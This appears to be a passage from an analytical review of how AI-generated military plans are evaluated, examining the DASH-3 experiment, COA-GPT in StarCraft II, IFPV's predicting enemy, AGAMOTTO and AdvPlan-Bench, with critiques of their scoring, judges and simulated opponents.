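Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind DASH, gave more reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training. Most participants knew air operations, but the problems included protecting a disabled Navy vessel and gathering intelligence on an unusual electromagnetic signal. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The organisers also deliberately limited people to an hour to solve the problems, to create time pressure.

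Both sides received the same briefing of about 20 pages. It ranged from the commander's intent to spreadsheets giving the probability that each missile or jammer would defeat a target. People often forgot or misremembered these details under pressure. The company behind the best tool had reformatted every spreadsheet and rewritten the text beforehand so that its software could use them. The reported planning time of under a minute doesn't appear to include that work.

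Much of the gap between 97% and 48% could therefore reflect how well each side recalled an unfamiliar briefing. Such recall is useful, because a staff in a real war would also have to handle new information quickly. But the result doesn't show that the tool would beat an experienced staff working with familiar data. A test that gave people the company's reformatted data and a quick way to search it would help separate memory from planning skill.

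The experiment also did not show whether the tools had overcome the weather problem from DASH-2. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so the organisers added its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. A tool could respond correctly to a closed airfield and still choose an infrared weapon on a cloudy day. Ohlund said weather was not a primary focus of DASH-3, although Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, whose squadron hosted the experiment, told SIGNAL Media that weather was important to include.

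One participant described some of the AI's output as "about 80% solutions" that gave people a good foundation to build on. Whether such a plan counted as viable would depend on how strict the standard was. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the six tools was ready for operational use, and that generating COAs is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

### Who judged the DASH plans

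The Air Force does not appear to have published who judged the plans, what made a plan viable, or whether the judges knew which plans came from a machine. Breaking Defense reports only that "the Air Force evaluated" them. The Air Force Research Laboratory's 711th Human Performance Wing was a partner in the experiments and collected data on operators during DASH-2, but that does not mean it graded the plans. The number of plans is also missing, so a score of 97% could mean 29 of 30 plans or 970 of 1,000.

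It is also unclear whether any enemy reacted. DASH-3 used a simulated combat scenario, which could have included hostile forces. None of the public accounts describes an enemy changing its behaviour in response to a plan, or mentions running the finished plans in a simulator to see whether they succeeded. A judge could have used the probabilities in the briefing to assess many of the plans without simulating a battle.

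It is safest to read 97% and 48% as pass rates on a check of unknown strictness, because nothing published supports treating them as success rates against an enemy. Both depot plans would count as viable by such a check, even though an adaptive enemy could stop one of them completely.

An older American trial shows how much more the Air Force could have published. *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (2016) describes an experiment with CADET, an earlier planning aid, in which nine officers, mainly colonels and lieutenant colonels, graded plans for five brigade-sized attacks. The researchers gave the human and computer products the same visual style and assigned them to the officers at random. The officers gave both essentially the same grades, though CADET's plans took about 20 minutes to produce and the human plans took about 16 person-hours. This test also had no simulated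 enemy and relied on opinions, but readers know who the graders were and how the researchers tried to keep the grades unbiased.

### COA-GPT's battle in StarCraft II

The COA-GPT trial did include a simulated enemy that returned fire. Goecks and Waytowich used StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game, and adjusted the speed, range and damage of its units to approximate military equipment. The scenario, called TigerClaw, is an attack across a dry riverbed. Blue has 16 units, including nine of armour and two of aviation, and Red has 17, most of them mechanized infantry. Blue starts on the west side and has to cross by bridge, destroy Red's forces and seize an objective called Lion on the east side.

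Two versions of GPT-4 wrote the plans, one from text alone and the other from text and a map image. Each plan orders every Blue unit either to move to a location and fight any enemy it meets on the way, or to attack a particular enemy unit. The unit keeps that order until the battle ends.

Red follows a script. Its ground units move to fixed positions to defend the three main crossings, and they open fire when Blue comes within range. Its one aviation unit flies a fixed patrol over the crossings and engages whatever comes close. Neither side changes its plan during a battle.

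Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans with each version of their system and ran each plan ten times, for 50 runs per version. StarCraft II is mostly deterministic, and the randomness in this scenario comes mainly from small variations in weapon speed, so ten runs of one plan produce nearly the same battle each time. As the researchers acknowledge, most of the spread in the results comes from differences between the five plans. The 50 runs are therefore much less informative than 50 separate plans would be.

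COA-GPT also tested versions in which a person gave the model feedback, using the same two instructions each time. The first was to send both aviation units against the enemy's aviation, and the second was to leave only a scout at one bridge and send the other ground units in two groups towards the enemy's artillery. Scores rose after feedback, which shows that the model could follow instructions and that these instructions worked well against this simulated enemy. But much of the tactical thinking in the final plans came from the person who wrote the instructions.

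### What the score counted

A plan earned 10 points for every Blue unit that advanced over a bridge and 10 for every Red unit destroyed. It lost 10 points for every Blue unit destroyed and 10 for every unit that retreated over a bridge it had already crossed. If C is the number of crossings minus retreats, K is the number of Red units destroyed and L is the number of Blue units lost, then:

score = 10 × (C + K − L)

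This formula can give very different battles the same score. Suppose all 16 Blue units cross. A cautious plan that destroys 12 Red units and loses two Blue units scores 160 + 120 − 20 = 260. A bloodier plan that destroys all 17 Red units and loses seven Blue units also scores 160 + 170 − 70 = 260. A commander might have good reasons to prefer either plan.

A unit that crosses a bridge and is then destroyed adds nothing to the total score, the same as a unit that never leaves its starting position. A unit that crosses and destroys one Red unit before it is lost adds 10 points. The score can therefore reward sending units to near-certain destruction. The mission was to seize Lion, but capturing Lion earned no points.

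### COA-GPT's results and its losses

Goecks and Waytowich compared COA-GPT with four computer agents from *Learning to Guide Multiple Heterogeneous Actors from a Single Human Demonstration* (Waytowich, Hare and colleagues, 2022). Each agent had learned the scenario by trial and error, over about 112,000 simulated battles against a scripted enemy. Two trained on a curriculum, which started them near the end of a battle that a human had played and moved the starting point back as they improved. The other two trained without it. In each pair, one agent saw the battlefield as an image and the other as a list of numbers.

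The 2022 results include average losses for the human and the four agents. For COA-GPT, Goecks and Waytowich published charts and a written comparison. The last column shows the score from casualties alone, before any points for bridges.

| Planner | Control over units | Blue units lost | Red units destroyed | Points from casualties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | throughout the battle | 2.80 | 17.00 | 142 |
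| Curriculum agent, image | throughout the battle | 2.94 | 13.17 | 102 |
| Curriculum agent, numbers | throughout the battle | 10.66 | 13.08 | 24 |
| Agent without curriculum, image | throughout the battle | 13.57 | 15.02 | 15 |
| Agent without curriculum, numbers | throughout the battle | 11.22 | 12.33 | 11 |
| COA-GPT, all versions | one order per unit | more than the other planners | similar to the agents | no figure published |

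The text-only version of COA-GPT had a higher average total score than each of the four trained agents without any human feedback, and it produced a plan in seconds with no training on the scenario. The best version, after feedback, scored 3.4% less than the human expert on average, but with only five plans from COA-GPT and 15 games by the expert, that gap is too small to settle which was better. The paper's abstract mentions the comparison with the expert and then claims "superiority" in generating sound plans more swiftly, which a hasty reader could take to mean that COA-GPT outscored both the expert and the trained agents.

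Goecks and Waytowich report that all versions of COA-GPT lost more friendly (Blue) units than the other planners, even after feedback. Taken literally, this means that every version lost more than the worst trained agent, which lost an average of 13.57 of Blue's 16 units, but the researchers may have meant the comparison more loosely. They suggest that COA-GPT lost more because it gave each unit a single order at the start, while the human and the trained agents could issue new orders throughout. This is plausible, but the trial can't confirm it, because the planners also differed in how they planned.

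COA-GPT's near-tie with the human is puzzling given its losses. If the 2022 averages also describe the expert's games in 2024, the human could have scored at most about 302 points, with 142 from casualties and 160 for getting all 16 units across. A gap of 3.4% is then about ten points, or one unit. But COA-GPT destroyed two to five fewer Red units than the human, about as many as the trained agents did, and it lost more of its own. Points otherwise come only from crossing bridges, so COA-GPT must have earned more there than the human did. Part of its high score apparently came from getting units across the river, whether or not they survived afterwards.

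The choice of measure therefore changes the ranking. The curriculum agent that used images lost 2.94 units, almost as few as the human, but COA-GPT beat it on total score. A commander who cared most about preserving the force would probably have preferred the older agent.

### Weaknesses that a fixed enemy cannot reveal

A scripted defence can still expose some bad plans. If a plan sends units one at a time into the range of several guns, Red will destroy them. A plan that sends a unit against an enemy it cannot defeat will also do badly. A rule check that looked only at fuel, distance and missing orders would miss both faults.

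The script can't show what would happen if Red responded to the plan as a whole. Under the second feedback instruction, a scout holds one bridge while most of the force moves towards the artillery. An adaptive Red could attack the isolated scout, or move the artillery before Blue arrived. The scripted Red does neither, so the score doesn't reflect whether the plan would survive such a response.

The same problem affects any plan that depends on Red staying where it is. If Blue concentrates everything on one crossing, Red never brings units over from the other two. Blue could also time its move to avoid the patrolling aircraft, because the patrol follows the same route in every battle. Red never retreats to draw Blue into an ambush, and it never attacks the area Blue has left behind. The scripted road closures in the depot example had the same weakness.

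The test also gave Blue perfect information. The prompt listed the type and exact position of every Red unit, so no plan could fail because a scout had missed something or Red had set up a decoy. Even an enemy that manoeuvred well could not have tested whether a plan depended on perfect information unless the researchers had also hidden some of its units.

A second enemy script would have improved the test with little extra work. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (2021) describes earlier Army work on the same map in which the computer could command Red to make an all-out attack. That attack is also scripted in advance, but a plan that does well against both a static defence and a general assault is less likely to depend on the enemy behaving in one particular way. Using both scripts would have roughly followed NATO's practice of testing each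 COA against two enemy COAs.

Training a stronger opponent would have taken more work. A common method is self-play, in which a program improves by playing against copies of itself. Waytowich and colleagues could not use its usual form because Blue and Red have different kinds of units. Goecks and Waytowich called their enemy model "simplistic" and planned to replace it with one that captures an enemy commander's intentions and strategy.

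### Gallitelli's criticism of the metrics

In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (2025), Major Vincenzo Gallitelli of the Italian Army objects to the measurements themselves. He compares COA-GPT's count of enemy losses with the body count that American commanders used to measure progress in Vietnam. He argues that a plan that destroys the most enemies may look best even when another could exploit a gap in the enemy's position and avoid much of the fighting. The count also leaves out harm to civilians, the enemy's will to fight and the long-term consequences.

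The comparison with Vietnam is partly fair. COA-GPT's score rewards destruction for its own sake, and a plan that reached Lion by going around the enemy would earn nothing for the Red units it avoided. But the score also subtracts Blue's losses, which a body count does not. Units in Vietnam also exaggerated enemy casualties to please their superiors, whereas a simulator counts simulated casualties accurately.

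Gallitelli also points out that the score gives all losses the same absolute value. One Red infantry unit counts as much as one Blue tank unit, and losing a leader or a symbolically important unit counts no more than any other loss. Giving units different weights could partly fix this, but a staff would have to agree on the weights and would probably want different ones for different missions.

His broader objection draws on Carl von Clausewitz, the nineteenth-century Prussian theorist of war, who used the word "friction" for the many small things that go wrong in war. Writers often use "fog of war" for uncertain information. Gallitelli finds neither friction nor fog in COA-GPT's test, which he describes as a fully observable and entirely deterministic world. He is right about the information, since the model was given the position of every enemy unit. "Entirely deterministic" is a slight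 overstatement because weapon speed varied at random, but that variation is a poor substitute for broken radios, late units and misunderstood orders.

Gallitelli warns that the result could be "tactical overfitting", meaning plans that are perfect for the simulated world but fail outside it. In machine learning, overfitting usually means that a program has fitted its training examples too closely to do well on new ones. The 2022 agents are more exposed to this because they fought about 112,000 battles on one map against the same kind of scripted enemy, whereas COA-GPT never trained on the scenario. But people wrote COA-GPT's feedback for this enemy, and Goecks and Waytowich tested it on no other scenario in the 2024 study, so there is no evidence that its scores would carry over to another map or opponent.

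Goecks and Waytowich do not appear to have replied publicly to Gallitelli, but they had conceded part of his case before his article appeared by acknowledging that the simulated enemy was simplistic. Gallitelli accepts that metrics are indispensable for planning forces and that COA-GPT's speed would let a staff consider dozens of alternatives, but he worries that commanders will mistake a score for a prediction.

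### COA-GPT at Project Convergence

The U.S. Army has continued to develop COA-GPT. According to an Army statement of 29 July 2026, the system was part of Project Convergence Capstone 6, the Army's largest experiment, at Fort Irwin, California, from 17 to 29 July. It now has a graphical interface that lets leaders show what they want by drawing on a shared map. The Army describes it as an experimental testbed for studying how soldiers and AI plan together, and says soldiers' feedback will guide the next improvements.

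The statement includes no success rates, casualty figures, comparison with human planners or mention of a simulated enemy. The 2024 scores are a poor substitute, because they came from versions of GPT-4 that are long out of date and the testbed lets researchers swap AI components. Soldiers can judge whether the interface is useful and whether a plan matches their intent. But the Army would need to test the plans against an opponent that does more than hold its position to find out whether they have become better at surviving an enemy's response.

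## IFPV: testing plans against an enemy that predicts

Huang and colleagues at Zhengzhou University in China built IFPV, a system dating from May 2026. It writes plans for an air attack on a defended command centre, then runs each plan in a simulator against an enemy that tries to predict where the attacking aircraft will go. The researchers present this as stricter verification than traditional rule-based checks. Their results suggest that the predicting enemy is usually somewhat harder to beat than a scripted one. They give much less evidence of how simulation compares with checking a plan on paper.

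### From an order to a checked plan

IFPV starts from a commander's order, such as to destroy the command centre, and a description of the battlefield that gives the position, health, ammunition and weapons of every unit on both sides. Three agents then produce the plan. The Pathfinder proposes routes, the Analyst assesses each route in a quick simulation, and the Planner writes the timed orders.

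Bombers carry out the main strike, while fighters escort them and attack the air defences. Much of the Planner's work is timing, because a bomber is safest if it arrives just after a fighter has disrupted the nearest battery.

The Validator, IFPV's rule check, then looks for errors in resources, timing and the logic of the actions, such as an order for a fighter with four missiles to fire five. It sends faulty plans back to the Planner for repair.

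The published results don't show how much this check contributes. Huang and colleagues tested versions of IFPV without the Pathfinder, the Analyst or the Planner, but no version without the Validator, and they do not report how many plans it rejected. Running the rejected plans in the simulator too would have shown which faults the simulator catches by itself and which ones only the rule check finds.

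### The simulated battle

The simulator, ACTS, uses a flat map of 260 by 160 units and updates the battle every 0.1 seconds. A run ends when Blue destroys the command centre, when Blue has lost all its aircraft, or after 20 simulated seconds. Red has long-range interceptors, shorter-range weapons, mobile air-defence units and air patrols.

Because Blue cannot change its plan during the run, its bombers fly on even if a mobile battery moves onto their route.

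Whether a shot hits depends partly on distance. For a weapon with maximum range R firing at a target at distance d, the simulator uses this formula:

hit probability = base probability × (α + β × (1 − d/R)), where α + β = 1

Beyond R the probability is zero. With invented values of 0.8 for the base probability, 0.4 for α and 0.6 for β, a shot hits 80% of the time at point-blank range, 56% at half the maximum range and 32% at R.

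An effective attack by a fighter also suppresses an air-defence unit for a set period, during which the unit fires more slowly and less accurately. If suppression doubled the time between shots and halved each shot's chance of hitting, the unit would score a quarter as many hits while suppressed. A rule check could confirm that the plan schedules the fighter's attack before the bombers arrive, but not that the unit would still be in the same place by then.

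### How the enemy learns to predict

Red's predictions come from a world model, which forecasts how the battle will develop. Huang and colleagues made it by training Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on recordings of battles in ACTS. Each training example gives the model a battle up to some moment, and the model predicts what follows. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original model unchanged.

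A language model writes its forecast as a series of tokens, which are short pieces of text such as parts of a number. Ordinary training penalises the model by −log(p) for each token, where p is the probability it gave to the correct one. The penalty grows as that probability falls. Every token counts equally, so an error about a fighter matters as much as an error about a bomber.

Huang and colleagues wanted Red to concentrate on the aircraft that decide the battle. They therefore multiply each penalty by a weight, in what they call EVA-Loss:

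loss = −(1/N) × Σᵢ (1/|Yᵢ|) × Σⱼ ωᵢⱼ × log P(yᵢⱼ | earlier tokens, Xᵢ)

Here N is the number of training examples, Xᵢ is the history in example i, and Yᵢ is the correct continuation, whose tokens are yᵢⱼ. The weight ωᵢⱼ is larger for tokens about valuable units, such as bombers, than for tokens about ordinary ones. If the weight is 3 for a bomber and 1 for a fighter, and the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5, the penalty is about 2.08 for the bomber and 0.69 for the fighter. Training therefore does more to correct errors about bombers.

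The trained model predicted positions in ACTS with an average error of 0.18, presumably in map units, and an error of 0.54 at the end of the forecast. Seven general-purpose language models had average errors between 0.95 and 18.01, but none had trained on ACTS, so the comparison mainly shows that training on a simulator helps a model predict that simulator. Huang and colleagues did not include the untrained Qwen3-8B in the comparison, or the simple assumption that each aircraft keeps its present course and speed. That assumption might do quite well over short intervals.

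In a separate comparison that isolated the effect of the weights, ordinary training gave an average error of 0.31 and EVA-Loss gave 0.16. To test whether the lower error made Red a better opponent, the researchers ran seven plans against Red with no world model, with an ordinarily trained one and with one trained with EVA-Loss. The table shows the share of runs in which Blue succeeded.

| Plan | No world model | Ordinary training | EVA-Loss |
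| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 62.0% | 90.0% | 53.3% |
| 2 | 66.0% | 80.0% | 53.3% |
| 3 | 84.0% | 50.0% | 53.3% |
| 4 | 66.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 5 | 68.0% | 70.0% | 66.7% |
| 6 | 74.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 7 | 78.0% | 80.0% | 73.3% |
| Average | 71.1% | 70.0% | 60.0% |

The ordinary world model barely changed the average, even though it predicted positions better than any of the general-purpose models. It made Red much easier to beat with plans 1 and 2. Huang and colleagues suspect that decoys misled it, which is plausible because some of IFPV's plans use one aircraft to draw the defenders' attention while others strike. An enemy that makes no forecast cannot be fooled in this way. The extra weight on bombers seems to have made Red stronger, since accurate prediction alone did not.

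Plan 3 is the best evidence for testing against an enemy that predicts. It was the most successful plan against Red without a world model, at 84%, so a staff that ran only that test would have chosen it. Against the full version of Red, it tied for the least successful, at 53.3%.

Huang and colleagues say little about how Red turns a forecast into an order. In their formula, Red takes the action to which the world model assigns the highest probability, given the battle so far. A model trained on recorded battles will tend to repeat what Red did in them, so its quality as an opponent depends partly on who or what commanded Red in those battles. The formula also requires Red to query the model at every step. A full-length run has 200 steps, and the stated protocol is 100 runs per plan, so testing one plan could take 20,000 queries, while a rule check needs none.

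### The formulas for scoring a plan

After the runs, IFPV computes each plan's success rate, counting a run as a success if Blue destroys the target. It also computes a cost and a deviation from the planned path. With N runs, these are:

cost = (1/N) × Σ (η₁ × aircraft lost + η₂ × ammunition used), summed over the runs

deviation = the average distance between each aircraft's planned and simulated positions, over all runs and time steps

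The weights η₁ and η₂ set how much each aircraft and each unit of ammunition adds to a plan's cost. IFPV then ranks the plans by Plan Quality Score (PQS), the weighted formula given earlier, which subtracts cost and deviation from the success rate. Before computing the score, IFPV rescales the deviation so that it can be combined with the other terms.

Penalising deviation is slightly odd, since Blue has to follow its orders exactly. The penalty might detect routes that the simulated aircraft cannot fly as drawn, although the Validator should have caught some of those. The published tables report success and losses separately but omit each plan's PQS, so readers cannot see how much the choice of weights affected the ranking.

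### Which software wrote the best plans

Huang and colleagues compared their planning agents with four language models by testing all five against the predicting enemy. They used an easy setting with sparse defences and a difficult one with denser, overlapping fire. Their "robust" success rate is the lower of the two results.

| Plans written by | Easy | Difficult | Average | Robust | Aircraft lost per run |
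| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IFPV's agents | 62.00% | 60.00% | 61.00% | 60.00% | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.00% | 50.67% | 49.33% | 48.00% | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 44.00% | 53.33% | 48.67% | 44.00% | 1.36 |
| GLM-5 | 26.67% | 0.00% | 13.33% | 0.00% | 2.25 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 4.00% | 1.33% | 2.67% | 1.33% | 2.29 |

IFPV's agents rank first on success, and the choice of weights would hardly affect their lead. Gemini 3.1 Pro's plans lost slightly fewer aircraft, but in a score based only on success and aircraft losses, they would rank first only if the penalty for losing one aircraft were more than 1.3 times the reward for a successful mission.

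The four language models apparently wrote their plans in one step, without the Analyst's estimates, so some of the advantage may come from simulating the routes beforehand. The two strongest of those models also did better in the difficult setting than in the easy one, so the labels don't reliably indicate how hard a setting was for a given plan.

The best-known claim for IFPV's planning is a 19.4% improvement in mission success over a single language model writing the plan in one step. Success rose from 72% to 86% of runs, or 14 percentage points, and average losses fell from 2.28 aircraft to 1.33. But Huang and colleagues measured both improvements against No_Brain, their scripted enemy, which they chose because it varied less. In the same test, success was 77% without the Analyst, 73% without the Planner and 65% without the Pathfinder. The version without the Pathfinder did worse than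 the single model, so dividing the work among agents doesn't always help.

### One set of plans, three enemies

To find out whether their predicting enemy was a harder test, Huang and colleagues took the four language models' plans and changed only the opponent, using No_Brain, GLM-5 as the Red commander, and the predicting enemy. They did not use GLM-5 as the opponent for its own plans, because it would have been testing itself.

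| Plans written by | Setting | Success against No_Brain | Success against GLM-5 | Success against the predicting enemy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | easy | 58.67% | 100.00% | 48.00% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | difficult | 54.67% | 73.33% | 50.67% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | easy | 53.33% | 53.33% | 44.00% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | difficult | 65.33% | 100.00% | 53.33% |
| GLM-5 | easy | 28.00% | not tested | 26.67% |
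| GLM-5 | difficult | 0.00% | not tested | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | easy | 6.67% | 66.67% | 4.00% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | difficult | 4.00% | 33.33% | 1.33% |

In the paper's main comparison, the predicting enemy raises the average suppression rate by 31.8% over a "traditional rule-based validator". That validator is apparently No_Brain, which fires at Blue's aircraft dozens of times in an average run. It cannot be a rule check, because a rule check does not run the plan and so has no suppression rate. The comparison does not include the Validator inside the planning loop.

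Even as a comparison of enemies, this table shows only a small difference. The predicting enemy lowered Blue's success rate by 0 to 12 percentage points.

The predicting enemy also left the ranking of the language models unchanged, so anyone using this test to choose which model should write the plans would have got the same answer from the script. In the easy setting, Gemini's plans ranked first against both No_Brain and the predicting enemy, followed by those of DeepSeek, GLM-5 and Qwen. In the difficult setting, DeepSeek's plans ranked first against both, followed by those of Gemini, Qwen and GLM-5. Huang and colleagues call their enemy "more discriminative" as well as stricter, but here the gap between the best and worst plans narrowed from 52 points to 44 in the easy setting and from 65 to 53 in the difficult one. The predicting enemy was more useful in the earlier test of seven individual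 plans, where it moved plan 3 from first place to joint last.

Red, the predicting enemy, fired between 1.4 and 3 times as many shots as No_Brain at the same plans, but in seven of the eight cases a smaller share of them hit. Prediction may give Red its advantage by helping it get its mobile units within range more often, since it does not seem to make individual shots more accurate.

The number of hits can be informative even when every plan fails. In the difficult setting, GLM-5's plans never succeeded against either enemy, so the suppression rate was 100% against both. But Blue took an average of 11.6 hits against No_Brain and 20.3 against the predicting enemy. Huang and colleagues reasonably argue that such figures show how exposed a failed plan was, and a staff could use them to decide which failed plan is worth repairing.

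GLM-5 was a weaker opponent than the No_Brain script. Plans succeeded more often against GLM-5 in five of the six cases, and equally often in the sixth. The difference was largest for Qwen's plans in the easy setting, where two thirds succeeded against GLM-5 and one in fifteen against No_Brain. GLM-5 usually scored more hits than the script, so it wasn't failing to shoot. It may have been hitting escorts while the bombers got through, although the table does not separate hits on escorts from hits on bombers. A language model can react to everything Blue does and still be easier to beat than a script, which is a reason to measure an adaptive enemy's strength before relying on it.

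### Seven plans in three rankings

A small case study comes closest to comparing a check of the written plans with a simulation. Huang and colleagues chose seven plans by IFPV's agents and ranked them in three ways. A language model graded the written plans, human experts ranked them, and the simulator ran them against the predicting enemy. The language model scored each plan from 1 to 5 on criteria that included risk avoidance, physical feasibility and coordination between aircraft, and IFPV combined the scores in a weighted sum.

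This check is looser than the Validator's because the grades are a language model's opinions. The Validator had presumably passed all seven plans already, but passing does not show which plans are better.

| Plan | Language model | Experts | Simulation | What happened in the simulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | stayed well hidden and drew little fire, but was slightly less efficient than plan 6 |
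| 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 | flew into fire that Red had prepared and lost heavily |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | succeeded, but its long route kept it under fire |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | succeeded with a standard approach |
| 5 | 6 | 4 | 4 | avoided fire and used its escorts well |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 | got through quickly and was the most efficient |
| 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | entered a crossfire and failed |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones. It is about 0.82 between the language model and the simulation, and about 0.96 between the experts and the simulation.

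The language model and the simulation agreed on the best plan, the worst plan and the rank of plan 3. They disagreed most about plans 2 and 5. Plan 2 read well, and the language model ranked it fourth, but it came sixth in the simulation, while plan 5 rose from sixth to fourth. Plans 1 and 4 also swapped second and third place. The experts disagreed with the simulation only about the top two, preferring plan 1 to plan 6.

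Huang and colleagues conclude that reading a plan can provide a first screening but cannot replace simulation. The case study supports this better for the language model than for the experts. The experts and the simulation chose the same top four plans, while the language model's top four included plan 2 instead of plan 5. The experts had already seen what was wrong with plan 2. Simulation could still be worthwhile when there are hundreds of plans rather than seven, because experts may not have time to read them all.

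The correlations measure agreement with the simulator, and the simulator may be wrong. The researchers treat the experts' preference for plan 1 as a limitation of human judgement. But plan 1 was better hidden, and an officer might well value concealment over speed in a real attack, where the enemy's positions are less certain than in ACTS.

The case study also fits badly with the earlier table of success rates. That table has seven plans numbered the same way, although Huang and colleagues do not state that they are the same plans. If they are, plan 7 succeeded in 73.3% of runs against the predicting enemy, more than any other, yet the case study ranks it last and describes it as a failure. Plans 1 and 2 both succeeded in 53.3% of runs but rank second and sixth. The ranking also considers losses, which could explain some of these differences, but not why the plan that succeeded most often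 counts as a failure. Perhaps the numbers refer to different plans, or the descriptions come from single runs. Until Huang and colleagues clear this up, the simulation ranking is a shaky standard for judging the other two.

### AGAMOTTO's search for a plan

A US project had trouble with the earlier step of finding a plan that could beat even a simple enemy. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a prototype that would let a small-unit leader test a plan during an operation. The prototype takes the situation from the Tactical Assault Kit, a command-and-control system that the US Army is modernising, and recreates it in a three-dimensional simulator. The enemy in the test was one squad of about ten soldiers at a known location. Corbett does not describe how the squad behaved, so it is unclear whether it reacted to Blue at all.

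AGAMOTTO can replay the leader's own plan or search for a new one. The replay gives movement times, the distances at which the two sides would open fire, and possible casualties. Soldiers in the simulator cannot enter buildings, take cover in them or call for artillery, which is a serious limitation when the test area is a training village. Corbett considers the results shallow but potentially useful for planning, and he has not yet tested whether they help real leaders.

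For the search, Blue's squad learned by trial and error over many simulated attempts, with rewards for good results. Corbett tried five versions of the training, each taking about two and a half to four hours. In four of them, including the one with the highest average reward, the squad killed no enemies, even though the rewards had levelled off, which normally suggests that a program has learned what it can. The reward also depended on distance and collisions, so the squad could probably score well by moving sensibly without winning the fight.

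The fifth version removed the rewards and penalties for kills and losses. It was the only version with any kills, averaging one kill and 0.5 friendly losses per attempt. Corbett did not count that as success either. He thinks the training settled too early on plans that were better than similar alternatives but far from the best available.

A stronger enemy would not have made this test more informative, because the plans were already failing against one squad in a known position. The results are more useful as a warning about scores, since anyone who looked only at the reward curve would have thought the search was working. Corbett proposes starting the search from the leader's own plan and improving on it, which should avoid hours of random searching, but he has not yet tested the idea.

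## How hard the opponent searches: AdvPlan-Bench and Go programs

AGAMOTTO spent hours searching for a way to beat one squad and found nothing good. A simulated enemy, Red, can also fail to find a good reply to Blue's plan. The plan then passes, but the pass alone doesn't show whether the plan is sound or Red missed a reply that would have beaten it.

### How many replies Red has to try

Suppose that one in every 100 possible replies would defeat a plan, and that Red draws its candidates at random. Each draw misses with a probability of 0.99, so:

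chance of finding the weakness in n draws = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

| Response budget | Chance if 1 reply in 100 works | Chance if 1 reply in 1,000 works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 16 | 15% | 1.6% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 299 | 95% | 26% |
| 2,995 | almost 100% | 95% |

A test with 16 random replies would therefore pass this plan about 85% of the time. For a 95% chance of finding a weakness, a tester needs to try roughly 3/p random replies, where p is the share of replies that work.

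These figures depend on how the software generates candidate replies. A reply that makes up 1% of a random generator's output might be the first thing an experienced officer would try. If the generator never produces that reply, the search will miss it no matter how many candidates it draws.

An opponent that uses the results of its earlier tries can find a weakness in far fewer tries. Suppose Red has to choose one of ten times and one of ten places for an attack, and only one of the 100 combinations defeats the plan. If attacking at the right time does some extra damage at every place, Red can try all ten times at one place, keep the most damaging time, and then try the other nine places. It finds the weakness in at most 19 tries. But if the other 99 combinations do no damage, Red's early tries don't help it choose where to look next.

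*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to get such clues when failures are rare. In one test, a simulated humanoid trained to stand fell in about one of every 110,000 random starts, and its whole training had taken only 300,000 attempts. Earlier versions of the program had fallen much more often, so the researchers used training records to build a predictor of dangerous starting positions. When they tested the positions it rated most dangerous, they typically needed about 33 attempts to find a fall. The experiment had no enemy, but Red could similarly practise on weaker plans first, provided the stronger plan fails in related ways.

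A search like this finds failures quickly but exaggerates how often they happen. One fall in 33 chosen positions doesn't mean the humanoid falls 3% of the time. Uesato and colleagues corrected for this by giving less weight to falls from positions the search had favoured. Without a similar correction, a plan's success rate measures how it does when Red is searching for its weak point, which may be much worse than usual.

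### Exploitability

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) defines the exploitability of a strategy as the amount an opponent's best response achieves above the value of the game. The value of the game is the result each side can guarantee with its best strategy. At the depot with two roads, Blue can guarantee 50 tonnes by splitting the load. Sending everything north delivers nothing against Red's best response, so that plan's exploitability is 50 − 0 = 50 tonnes. The split plan's exploitability is zero.

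Calculating exploitability exactly requires working through every possible sequence of moves, which is impossible in a large game. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) therefore used search and training to build an opponent that approximates the best response. This gives a lower bound on exploitability. If Red finds a reply that cuts a plan's delivery from 50 tonnes to 20, the plan's exploitability is at least 30 tonnes, and a better search might raise that figure. If Red finds nothing, the true figure could still be anywhere from zero to 50.

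### AdvPlan-Bench's response budgets

In August 2026, Kapanova and colleagues made the amount of search an explicit setting in AdvPlan-Bench. The benchmark has 150 invented scenarios, 30 for each of five templates: urban stability, maritime interdiction, coordination across several domains, suppression of air defences, and humanitarian evacuation. Blue's plan stays fixed in each scenario. Red draws between 1 and 16 candidate plans and plays the one with the highest quality score, which the benchmark calculates as follows:

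quality = 0.5 × effectiveness − 0.3 × cost − 0.2 × risk

It then compares the two sides' plans:

advantage = (Blue's quality − Red's quality + 2) / 4

Quality can range from −1 to 1, so advantage ranges from 0 to 1, and 0.5 means that the two plans have equal quality.

| Red's response budget | Red's average quality | Blue's average advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | .163 | .518 |
| 2 | .221 | .503 |
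| 4 | .265 | .492 |
| 8 | .288 | .486 |
| 16 | .313 | .480 |

The benchmark also includes a simplified battle simulator, in which Blue's win rate fell from .900 (135 scenarios) with a budget of one to .820 (123 scenarios) with a budget of eight. Kapanova and colleagues conclude that a sampled adversarial response can change how strong a plan appears.

Vidra and colleagues reported almost the same results in September 2026 for COA-Bench, a companion benchmark with 50 scenarios. Advantage fell from .516 to .485 and the win rate from .920 to .820 when the budget rose from one to eight. This is weak confirmation, because the two papers share their authors, templates and scoring formulas.

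### Why Blue's advantage falls

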